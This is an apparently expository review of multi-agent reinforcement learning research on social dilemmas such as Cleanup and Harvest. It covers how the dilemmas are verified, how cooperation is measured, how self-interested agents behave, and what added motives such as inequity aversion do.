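In an invented five-player version of Cleanup, each free-rider in a group with k cleaners earns 20 + 20k points, and each cleaner earns 20k − 10. Comparing a player's two payoffs when j of the other four players clean shows what that player should do. If it free-rides, it earns 20 + 20j. If it cleans, there are j + 1 cleaners, so it earns 20(j + 1) − 10 = 20j + 10.

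| Others cleaning | Earnings from free-riding | Earnings from cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 |

An agent always gets 10 more reward by free-riding than by cleaning. The case meets every condition that Hughes and colleagues set. If all five agents clean, each gets 90, which is more than the 20 each gets if none do and the 10 an agent gets if it cleans alone. There is also both fear, because free-riding is better when nobody else cleans (20 against 10), and greed, because it is better when everyone else does (100 against 90).

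At the same k, the two original formulas differ by 30, but this is the difference between a free-rider and a cleaner in the same group, not what one player gains by switching. Suppose each cleaner added 40 points to everyone's earnings instead of 20, so that free-riders earned 20 + 40k and cleaners 40k − 10. Free-riders would still earn 30 points more than the cleaners in their group. But with j others cleaning, a player would earn 40j + 30 by cleaning and only 40j + 20 by free-riding, so cleaning would be the selfish choice and there would be no dilemma. Lower earnings for cleaners than for free-riders in a recorded episode therefore don't establish that anyone is making a sacrifice.

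The conditions as Hughes and colleagues print them can lead readers into this mistake. They write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a group with ℓ cooperators. Their second condition is R_c(N) > R_c(0), but a group with no cooperators has no cooperator's payoff to average, so R_c(0) has to mean the lone cooperator's payoff, R_c(1). Their fear and greed conditions compare R_d(i) with R_c(i), which is the same-group comparison, although they correctly define the diagram as plotting R_d(ℓ) against R_c(ℓ + 1). Guo and colleagues repeat the slip in their SocialJax paper. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a study of people playing Cleanup, avoids it by counting cooperators only among the other players, so the second condition for five players becomes R_c[4] > R_c[0].

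### Producing cooperators and defectors

Drawing the curves requires agents that reliably play each role, so Hughes and colleagues altered the worlds to force agents into those roles. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Both worlds met the test for a real dilemma. In Cleanup, the agents' payoffs showed greed, and the 2025 study found the same pattern in its human players.

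Other researchers create the roles through training. For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did much the same with Melting Pot worlds, but their cooperators shared only part of their rewards. With language models, a prompt can assign the role. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score.

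These methods give fairly consistent results for Cleanup. Both papers by Guo and colleagues report greed. There was no fear in OpenSocialJax, because a lone cleaner among defectors earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected. Its version of Cleanup is therefore closer to Chicken than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a little cleaning is weak evidence of concern for others, since a selfish agent would clean if nobody else did.

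Results for Harvest conflict. Willis and colleagues found that defecting always earned more reward, as did Guo and colleagues in OpenSocialJax, so both greed and fear were present. In SocialJax, an agent whose partners all cooperated did better by cooperating too, so only fear was present. One defector was enough to ruin SocialJax's open orchard, presumably including the defector's own later harvest. The maps and rules differ, but so do the policies, which can greatly affect the result. Guo and colleagues also list Coins among the SocialJax worlds where cooperating with cooperators earns more. Under the original rules, however, an equally quick player who grabs every coin would score 75 points where a cooperator would score 50. Perhaps their defectors were worse at collecting coins.

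When players differ, a single pair of curves can hide a group that has no incentive to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore drew separate curves for each type of agent in unequal versions of Coins and Harvest, such as one where some agents get more reward per apple. Both types got more reward from defecting.

### How strong the temptation is

A world can pass these checks whether defecting yields a slightly or vastly higher payoff. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) measures this difference with a number from game theory called the selfishness level. Suppose each player receives its own payoff plus α times the sum of everyone's payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player would gain by changing its choice alone.

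In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α for cooperating and 4 + 4α for defecting. These are equal at α = 0.5, which is the selfishness level. Roesch and colleagues give the general formula as

$$\alpha = \frac{T-R}{2R-T} \quad \text{if } T > R, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The printed formula is correct only when S is 0. Otherwise the denominator should be 2R − T − S. For the Chicken game with R = 3, P = 0, S = 1 and T = 4, the printed formula gives 0.5, but the correct level is 1. At 0.5, defecting against a cooperator still yields 6.5, while cooperating yields 6. In the five-player cleaning case, cleaning lowers the cleaner's score by 10 points and raises the group's total by 70, so the level is 10/70, or about 0.14.

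A Stag Hunt always scores 0 because two players who are already cooperating have no reason to stop. The measure thus covers only greed, not fear, so agents can still fail badly in a world that scores 0.

For a two-player sequential dilemma, Roesch and colleagues apply the formula to every state where the players face a dilemma and take the highest value, so a single state that allows gross exploitation determines the score for the whole world. They could not compute the level for Cleanup and Harvest, so they set α by hand and found that α = 100 noticeably improved the group's welfare. At that value, an agent counts its own apple as 101 and anyone else's as 100. This is almost a shared reward, so the experiment gives little evidence of how strong the temptation is in either world.

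Willis and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the self-interest level, by training agents. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which agents still prefer to cooperate. In the five-player case, a cleaner loses 10 points and each of the other four players gains 20, so cleaning changes the cleaner's income by −10s + 20(1 − s), which is positive when s is below two-thirds.

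To find the level in a simulated world, the researchers first trained seven agents on their own rewards, then lowered s in steps until the group's total was no longer statistically below the best they had measured. The level was about 0.29 for Harvest and 0.25 for Cleanup. This means an agent has to value another agent's apple at 40% of its own in Harvest and 50% in Cleanup, compared with 12.5% in the invented case. The two levels are too close to rank the worlds. Each is based on only five training runs, and the difference between them depends on the significance cutoff. Cleanup's total at s = 0.29 was below the best with a p-value of 0.06, which was significant under the researchers' cutoff of 0.1. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, both worlds would have scored 0.29.

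### Failures that look like selfishness

Even a world that has passed the check can mislead researchers, because agents may fail in it for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. Hughes and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of acting well as a group from temporal credit assignment, the difficulty of linking an act to consequences that arrive much later. An agent alone in the world would also face the credit assignment problem.

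Cleaning is hard for agents to discover in Cleanup. The river starts too dirty for apples to grow, so an agent earns nothing for cleaning the first tiles. Willis and colleagues note that under the default rules, waste accumulates faster than one agent can remove it. They had to slow the accumulation for smaller groups. When they tuned their algorithm on a single agent, they also capped the waste at the level where any cleaning would produce some apples. They then started all further training from an agent that had already learned to clean and harvest.

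SocialJax's agents, which trained on their own rewards without this help, earned a total of 0 in Cleanup. With no apples, they had nothing to free-ride on, so the score does not show that selfishness caused the failure. The agents that Willis and colleagues had taught to clean behaved more like agents facing a temptation. In one recorded run, three of them cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when apples stopped appearing.

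Externality Mushrooms is a clearer example of a world that appeared to pose a dilemma but did not. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms, which reward the eater alone, and everyone ended up with little. But when Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added the others gradually, the agents learned to eat more green mushrooms, whose reward the whole group shares. The Schelling diagram showed that agents were generally better off with this second policy even if they cared only about their own reward. Each mushroom gives its reward immediately, but eating it also makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits again when others eat the new growth. This later benefit came too late for agents trained from scratch to connect it with what they had done.

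An agent can also benefit from another agent's action without seeing it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards give the example of a driver who takes a parking spot without seeing that a neighbor chose to leave it free. An agent in that position is unlikely to learn the value of cooperation.

Control runs help to separate such failures from real temptation:

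| Control run | If the agents still fail | If they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Train all agents on a shared reward | Learning is at least part of the problem | Conflicting interests are a possible cause |
| Train one policy to steer every agent | The task is hard even without a conflict | The conflict, or learning alongside other learners, is a possible cause |
| Teach the skill, then restore each agent's own reward | Defecting probably pays, or the agents are losing the skill | The agents had never found the better outcome |

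Shared reward is the most common control, but it changes the agents' feedback as well as their interests. A cleaner trained on its own reward gets nothing when a neighbor eats an apple, but under shared reward it gets a signal immediately, so success may come from better feedback. Shared reward also makes it hard to learn which actions helped, because an idle agent gets as much as a busy one. In SocialJax's Cleanup, agents earned 970 in total on a fully shared reward, but 1,780 when each counted another's apple as worth half as much as its own. A poor result on shared reward therefore doesn't prove that the world is unlearnable.

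Having one program steer every agent removes any conflict of interest, as *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* acknowledges about its own method, so it is useful as a control. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) used it in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, in a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Two agents get 25 points each if they reach the stag together. An agent gets 2 points for reaching a plant and loses 1 for reaching the stag alone. The researchers made eight variants by fixing or randomizing where the agents and the stag start, and by having the stag either approach the nearest agent or wander at random.

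In five variants, independent learners mostly learned to hunt together. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they almost always settled for plants. Tuning the algorithm and training for 48 million steps instead of 4 million made no difference. When the researchers removed the reward for plants for the first half of training, the agents learned to hunt. After the reward returned for the second half, they still hunted often enough to earn far more than they could have from plants.

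Yasir and colleagues used both kinds of policy to fill in the payoff matrix. For the variant where only the stag's movement was random, R was about 15.3, T and P about 2, and S about 0.4. These payoffs create fear but no greed, so this is a genuine Stag Hunt. They conclude that complexity pushes agents toward the safe equilibrium. Fear can also have that effect. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), which used an earlier version of this world, describes how independent learners give up hunting when the reward for hunting alone is low enough, which makes their partners less willing to hunt too.

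But fear that the partner won't hunt should matter little here. With payoffs of 25, 2 and −1, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than about 12% of the time. Yasir and colleagues call foraging "risk-dominant", but the usual test assumes the partner is equally likely to make either choice, and hunting then has a much higher expected payoff. In their control experiment, a single policy steered both agents to maximize their combined reward, and it failed in the same three variants although it had no partner to distrust. The world does pose a real dilemma, but the agents probably fail mostly because two of them rarely catch a wandering stag together by chance, so they learn to forage before they discover what hunting is worth.

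In Harvest, by contrast, the controls suggest that the dilemma is real. Willis and colleagues' agents learned to look after the orchard when alone, and groups of two to four still did so in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the orchard collapsed. Each agent now bore a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting, but it also had to learn alongside more agents, so either change could have caused the collapse. When the researchers kept the group at seven and changed only how much reward the agents shared, the orchard recovered, which is good evidence of a conflict of interest. Even so, the seven agents together never harvested as much as one had alone. With rewards fully shared, all of them would have earned more if six had stood idle in an empty corner and left the orchard to the seventh.

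## Training self-interested agents and measuring what they do

Once a world has passed these checks, researchers can run the basic experiment, in which they train several agents, each on the reward it collects itself, and observe how the agents treat one another. A rising reward means that an agent alone in a world is getting better at its task, but Perolat and colleagues showed that reward is not a reliable measure of skill in a group. Twelve agents that all get better at harvesting can empty an orchard sooner and all end up with fewer apples. One agent's reward is an even worse guide to the group's condition, because it can rise when the orchard is healthy or when the agent has driven its neighbors away from the remaining apples.

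### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues therefore describe a group with four numbers. Suppose that N agents play for T steps. Agent i collects a total return of R_i, and t_i is the average time step at which it collects a reward. I_{i,t} is 1 if agent i is in time-out at step t, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency (U), equality (E), sustainability (S) and peace (P) are then:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T} \qquad\qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

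$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i \qquad\qquad P = \frac{NT - \sum_i \sum_t I_{i,t}}{T}$$

Researchers average U, S and P over many episodes.

Perolat and colleagues' formula defines efficiency as the group's total reward per step, although their text describes it as an average over players. Later papers also define it differently. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) uses the average return per agent. If ten agents each collect 67 apples in 1,000 steps, their efficiency is 0.67 under the original formula and 67 under the *Gossip Agents* definition.

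Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Suppose four agents finish with returns of 50, 50, 0 and 0. The double sum runs over 16 ordered pairs. Eight of them pair a rich agent with a poor one and differ by 50, and the rest differ by 0, so the sum is 400. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, and equality is 1 − 400/800 = 0.5. If one agent had taken all 100 points, equality would be 0.25. The lowest possible score is 1/N, or about 0.08 with twelve agents, so scores from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The formula also fails when fines push returns below zero. For example, two agents with returns of 10 and −5 get an equality score of −0.5.

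Equality can be high even when agents have depleted the apples, since four agents with one apple each get a perfect equality score of 1. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports high equality in Harvest under every training method, including those whose agents left hardly any apples on the map.

The equality score can also be high when one agent is very poor. If six agents earn 100 each and a seventh earns nothing, the score is 0.86. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. The paper therefore adds two measures, the lowest individual return and Nash welfare. Nash welfare is based on multiplying the agents' returns together, so it drops to zero if any agent gets nothing.

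Sustainability measures when, on average, agents collect rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, a group that harvests evenly throughout scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard at an even rate over the first 200 steps scores about 100. Eccles and colleagues express this time as a fraction of the episode, so even harvesting scores 0.5. Neither version measures how much the agents harvest, so picking one apple every 100 steps scores about the same as picking one every step.

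Peace is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents and a 25-step time-out for each hit, 48 hits in 1,000 steps remove 1,200 agent-steps of play and lower peace from 12 to 10.8. Missed shots don't affect the score, and neither does keeping away from a neighbor that shoots.

### Gathering and Wolfpack: conflict as a learned skill

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent Q-learners in many versions of Gathering, which differed in how long apples took to return and how long a removed player stayed out. Each agent had a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions gradually fell to a tenth. After 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, the researchers measured how often the agents fired their beams.

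Agents fired often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and seldom when apples were plentiful and removals were short. The results are less clear when only one of the conditions for frequent firing held, because Leibo and colleagues write in one place that either condition led to high aggression and in another that both were needed. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

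Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict cost", but only the target loses that time. A longer time-out gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. This helps the attacker only if the rival would have taken apples that the attacker could have eaten. When apples came back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents that gave future rewards a lot of weight didn't learn to attack.

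In versions where apples were scarcer, agents that valued future rewards more attacked more readily. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that chasing and hitting a rival takes 10 steps, during which the agent forgoes an apple at step 5 and another at step 10. It then gets one extra apple every 5 steps for the next 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost apples are worth 1.9 points when the chase begins and the ten extra ones 6.9, so the agent gains by attacking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost apples are worth 0.9 and the extra ones only 0.5, so the agent would leave its rival alone because the extra apples come too late to make up for the lost ones.

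In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues counted the wolves present at each capture. The number rose with the bonus for hunting together and with the capture radius. Some pairs cooperated by meeting first and then going after the prey, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. The effect of the radius is weaker evidence of cooperation than the effect of the bonus. If a wolf counts as present whenever it is inside the radius, a wider radius raises the count even if neither wolf changes its behavior.

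The researchers then changed the agents instead of the worlds:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | more beam use | fewer lone captures |
| More weight on future rewards | more beam use | more lone captures |
| Ten times as many stored past steps to learn from | less beam use | fewer lone captures |

They explain most of these results by which behavior is harder to learn. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behavior, which is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. A larger store of past steps gives an agent more experience of how the other agent behaves. That helps wolves coordinate, and in Gathering it helps agents dodge more than it helps them aim.

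Leibo and colleagues don't explain why patient wolves hunted alone more often. The result is puzzling because waiting for a partner means giving up a quick reward for a larger one later, which should suit a patient agent.

The agents' reward was the same throughout each of these comparisons, so a pair with small networks that rarely fires is just as selfish as a pair with large networks that fires constantly. The pairs differ only in what they have learned. A low rate of aggression in Gathering is therefore weak evidence of a peaceful disposition, particularly early in training.

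### Twelve agents in one orchard

Perolat and colleagues used the same kind of learner in Harvest. They first trained one agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. An agent trained this way could therefore learn restraint when it got the whole benefit.

They then put twelve independent learners in a large open orchard. Training went through three phases:

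1. **Naivety** lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and ate apples when they happened on them. They gradually learned to head for dense patches, and they quickly stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, and efficiency was close to the highest it would ever be.
2. **Tragedy** followed, with a low point around episode 1,500. Every agent now harvested as fast as it could. The orchard was bare about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when acting at random.
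3. **Maturity** began after that low point and lasted for the rest of training. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, they could remove a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. They went on to fire in times of greater and greater abundance. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their starting levels.

The recovery came from the time-outs, which reduce the number of agents eating at any moment and give the apples time to grow back. Agents have to fire often to sustain this, since with 25-step time-outs it takes 120 hits in 1,000 steps to keep an average of three agents out of play.

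The orchard was in good condition during two periods, first because the agents were bad at harvesting and later because they kept knocking one another out. Efficiency and sustainability were similar in both periods, and only the peace score clearly differed. There is no evidence that agents held back for the sake of the others in either period.

Perolat and colleagues repeated the training without the beam to test its role. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam sustained the orchard, but it doesn't show whether the beam did so only by reducing the number of harvesters or also by letting some of them hold territory.

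In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam, and that agent became territorial. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, shoot intruders and keep a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven roamed more widely, stripped most of the remaining orchard and earned less. All twelve had the same learning algorithm and reward for eating an apple. The armed agent conserved apples because it would probably get to eat them later, while an unarmed agent that left an apple would probably have lost it to a neighbor.

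When every agent had a beam, no agent had a selfish reason to stop using it. After 3,000 episodes, policies that used the beam earned more than policies that didn't, whatever mix of the two the other agents followed. But the group's average return was highest when about seven of the twelve agents did not fire. The agents all learned to fire, which left the group better off than if the orchard had been stripped but worse off than if some of them had not fired.

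In the maps that Perolat and colleagues compared, walls made it easier for agents to keep others out and made returns less equal. Inequality was greatest where regions had one entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time.

To see whether an early leader stayed ahead, researchers tracked the returns of the most successful agent from the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up on a map with four equally rich regions, but never did on a map where one region had denser apples. Early success brought no lasting advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

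When one of four agents wins everything in an episode, equality for that episode is 0.25, whether the agents take turns winning or the same one always wins. Over many episodes, agents that take turns are perfectly equal. Researchers therefore also need to track each agent's returns across episodes.

The link between exclusion and conservation also appears in Melting Pot. Agapiou and colleagues note that in the walled version of Harvest, agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they first learn to keep others out of their territory.

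Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource without advanced reasoning. They point out that lobster fishers and participants in laboratory experiments have also divided common resources into territories. The conclusion is reasonable as a claim about sustaining a resource, but it doesn't show that the agents are considerate. The agents can't bargain, build consensus or appeal to an authority, as Perolat and colleagues acknowledge, so the excluded agents never agreed to the arrangement.

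A high score for efficiency or sustainability is therefore not evidence of goodwill. Restraint in an open orchard without a beam would be stronger evidence, because an agent that spares an apple there mostly benefits others. The self-interested agents in this study overharvested under those conditions.

### What later reruns found

Later studies have reproduced the tragedy more reliably than the recovery. Wu and Silva trained ten independent Q-learners in a 2019 open-source version of Harvest, with time-out beams, and averaged the results over ten runs. The return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Wu and Silva report no later recovery, even though they trained the agents for 10,000 episodes. Perolat and colleagues recorded their mature agents after 3,900.

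The agents in this rerun did use their beams, and they spent more time in time-out than the study's other agents, which received extra reward for a good reputation. Fighting alone was not enough to save the orchard, perhaps because these agents saw only five squares in each direction, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original, which would make it harder to aim or guard an area. The map, group size and network also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Wu and Silva agree with the original explanation that sustainability in the 2017 experiment came from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint.

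Guo and colleagues reran standard algorithms across all nine SocialJax worlds. Their main algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts an agent's policy directly while limiting how much each update can change it. The table compares the group's total return when agents trained on their own rewards with its total return when they trained on a shared reward. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, or two to four agents can mine gold together for 8 points each.

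| World | Own reward | Shared reward | Own as a share of shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 970 | 0% |
| Harvest (Open) | 67 | 420 | 16% |
| Harvest (Partnership) | 69 | 342 | 20% |
| Harvest (Closed) | 71 | 338 | 21% |
| Gift Refinements | 105 | 505 | 21% |
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 24% |
| Externality Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 58% |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 61% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 227 | 63% |

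Self-interested training did worse in every world, but the gap varied widely. All the agents pursued only their own reward, so the percentages don't measure how selfish they were. The percentages also depend on more than the dilemma. The zero in Cleanup, for example, probably reflects how hard it is for agents to discover cleaning.

The three Harvest results are the most informative to compare with the 2017 work. On the open map, self-interested agents left about one apple, while agents trained on a shared reward left about 24. Walls hardly helped the self-interested agents, which collected 71 apples on the closed map and 67 on the open one. They evidently didn't learn to conserve the apples in a room even where one agent could guard it.

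Exclusion is therefore one possible way out of the tragedy, but self-interested learners don't reliably find it. The SocialJax results don't directly contradict those of Perolat and colleagues, because SocialJax uses a different learning algorithm and Melting Pot's slower regrowth rule, which delays the benefit of guarding a patch. But the results do mean we can't safely assume that learning in a commons naturally passes through stages of naivety, tragedy and maturity.

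The return in Coins doesn't show how many coins of each color the agents took, so the behavior count is also needed. The self-interested pair collected about 101 coins of their own colors and finished with 39 points between them. Each coin of the partner's color lowers the pair's total by 1 point, so they must have taken about 62 of them. A pair that ignored color would have taken roughly equal numbers of each and finished near zero. These agents favored their own color somewhat, although either color gave the agent that took it the same 1 point. These numbers are not enough to tell whether this was a form of reciprocity or a side effect of training.

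Guo and colleagues ran their main comparison with a single network that controlled all the agents in a world. Sharing a network speeds up training but could push the agents toward the same behavior. The researchers repeated the comparison with a separate network for each agent and got nearly identical learning curves, so sharing probably didn't cause the poor results.

### What to log and repeat

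Agents can behave differently at different stages of training. In recordings published by Perolat and colleagues, the orchard is full after 100 episodes, bare after 1,100 and full again after 3,900. A researcher who tested the agents only once could have reached any of three conclusions about the same learning rule. Researchers should therefore report their measures throughout training and save copies of the agents at several points. They should also continue training well past the first plateau, because a result that looks stable may still change.

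A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Different seeds can lead to different societies, so an average over seeds may not describe any of them. In one of the reward-sharing experiments by Willis and colleagues, each Harvest agent kept 46% of its own reward. Over five seeds, the group's total return averaged 208 with a standard deviation of 231. When returns can't fall below zero, a spread this large suggests that some runs did well while others collapsed. Plotting each run separately would show whether that happened.

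Papers also need to report the number of seeds. A conference reviewer had to ask Perolat and colleagues how many runs their main learning curves averaged. Guo and colleagues list a configuration for Cleanup with 300 million training steps and one seed. They presumably ran it more than once, since they give standard deviations for their returns, but a reader who copied the configuration would get a single run. Five seeds are enough to reveal a large difference between two methods but too few to estimate how often a rare outcome occurs.

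Experiments need several measures, including what each agent did, because the four scores can move in opposite directions. In Wu and Silva's reputation experiments, sharing opinions with the whole population gave the highest return and sustainability but the lowest equality. Counts of behavior can also mislead on their own. When Guo and colleagues gave agents an added motive to care only about others' rewards, the agents left about 38 apples on the open Harvest map and collected 255. Agents under a shared reward left 24 and collected 420. A count of uneaten apples alone would have ranked the first group as better stewards, even though they were holding back too much.

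A useful log records each agent's return, when it ate each apple, each shot it fired and the target, and where it spent its time. Researchers can calculate the group scores from this log afterwards, but if they save only the scores, they lose these details.

Perolat and colleagues give the episode length as 1,000 steps in some places and 1,100 in another. They give the beam's length as 20 squares in the appendix but 10 for the main run. Such discrepancies matter when the effect under study depends on which agents can hit each other. Two of the paper's reviewers asked for the source code, which would have shown which values were used.

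**Recordings of play.** One of the two reviewers who asked for the code also found the videos extremely helpful for understanding the agents' behavior. Recordings can show roles that aren't visible in the group's total return. In Willis and colleagues' recording of Cleanup with reward sharing, one agent cleans full-time and eats no apples, and is rewarded through its share of what the others eat. Researchers should show a typical run and state in advance the rule for choosing it, because among hundreds of episodes they can find one that illustrates almost anything.

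## Adding motives and institutions that make agents cooperate

Self-interested learners mostly strip the orchard and leave the river dirty, while people in similar dilemmas often do better. Researchers have therefore tried adding motives or institutions that the learners lack. The motive is an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to the points an agent collects. The institutions include public records of punishments and contracts that agents can't break.

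*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* acknowledges that an intrinsic reward is mathematically equivalent to a bonus from the environment. Only the researchers' interpretation makes it a drive inside the agent. An agent with a fairness term in its reward still maximizes a number whose formula a person chose. It therefore matters, in each experiment, what the designer supplied and what arose in training.

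### Inequity aversion

The best-known added motive is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. It comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a person loses utility both by earning less than others and by earning more. Hughes and colleagues adapted it to worlds that run over many steps. At step t, agent i in a group of N trains on the reward

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

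where r is the ordinary reward, α is the strength of envy and β is the strength of guilt. The comparison uses smoothed rewards e, which each agent accumulates as

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Without smoothing, an agent would envy whoever happened to bite into an apple at that instant. The discount factor γ and a second constant λ set how quickly past rewards fade. Each agent also sees everyone's smoothed reward at every step. (The published formula has a wrong index in its last term. The version here follows the single-move formula that it generalizes.)

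The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 2, and the others have 6, 6, 2 and 2. Two agents are ahead of it by 4 each, so its envy penalty is 5/4 × (4 + 4) = 10. Nobody is behind it, so it has no guilt penalty. If it eats an apple at this step, it trains on a reward of 1 − 10 = −9.

The agent can reduce this penalty by fining a neighbor that is ahead. A fine takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the target. The agent's smoothed reward drops to 1, so it now trails the other leader by 5 and the remaining two agents by 1 each, and its envy penalty falls to 5/4 × 7 = 8.75. Ignoring fading and guilt, the agent gives up 1 point once to reduce its penalty by 1.25 points per step, so it has a private reason to punish.

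The guilt penalty is small by comparison at any one step, but it recurs until the gap closes. An agent with 6 whose four neighbors each have 2 loses only 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 per step. If γλ were 0.97, an extra apple would eventually take about 0.05 ÷ 0.03 = 1.7 points from an agent already ahead of everyone, more than the one point it adds.

Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy helped only in Harvest. In Cleanup groups of five guilt-averse agents, two came to clean a lot of waste consistently. In Harvest, guilt helped slightly and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the orchard lasted.

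Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents can learn from each penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce the inequality by cleaning, because the others then have more to eat. In Harvest, the guilt signal depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes too fast for agents to learn restraint, whereas a fine arrives just as an agent overeats. In Cleanup, a fine can discourage an agent from staying in the orchard but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

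Both solutions have drawbacks. Each fine in Harvest destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines. Guilt avoids that waste, but it works only if most agents feel it, because selfish agents can exploit the guilty ones.

When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared for both guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. A late penalty still reduces the total reward for overeating or free-riding, so these motives seem to work largely by giving agents prompt feedback about harm that would otherwise show up much later, and only partly by changing which actions are worthwhile.

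The researchers also put the two motives into simple two-player worlds with buttons. Guilt-averse agents gave away their own apples, which could only lower their score. Envy, the motive that protects the orchard, made agents spiteful in this setting. They pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained no points from it.

### Sharing rewards, but not completely

Inequity aversion penalizes any gap. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a preferred ratio between its own reward and other agents' rewards. Psychologists call this preference social value orientation and express it as an angle. If an agent has reward r and the others average r̄, the observed angle is

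$$\theta = \arctan(\bar r / r)$$

and the agent trains on its own reward minus w × |target angle − θ|, where w is a weight. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means that only the others should earn anything. An agent with 6 whose neighbors average 2 observes an angle of about 18°. Only the ratio matters, so a 45° agent is as content when everyone has 1 point as when everyone has 100.

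The researchers trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, and drew five agents for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, while others had a spread of angles around a mean.

| Population | Total return, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total return, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
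| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists were productive but very unequal. Their agents wanted only others to earn, but someone still had to collect the apples, so a few agents did this while most did the supporting work.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations do better, and the median agent did earn more in them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed 75° groups could have succeeded because of their diversity or because of a better average angle. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the mixed populations were ahead by about 100 points in Harvest, less than half the standard deviation among them, and both kinds of population failed in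 Cleanup.

In one successful mixed population per world, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept farther from their neighbors, which spread the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and left for the river while they could still see apples. The agents learned these behaviors even though the designer had specified only a ratio of rewards.

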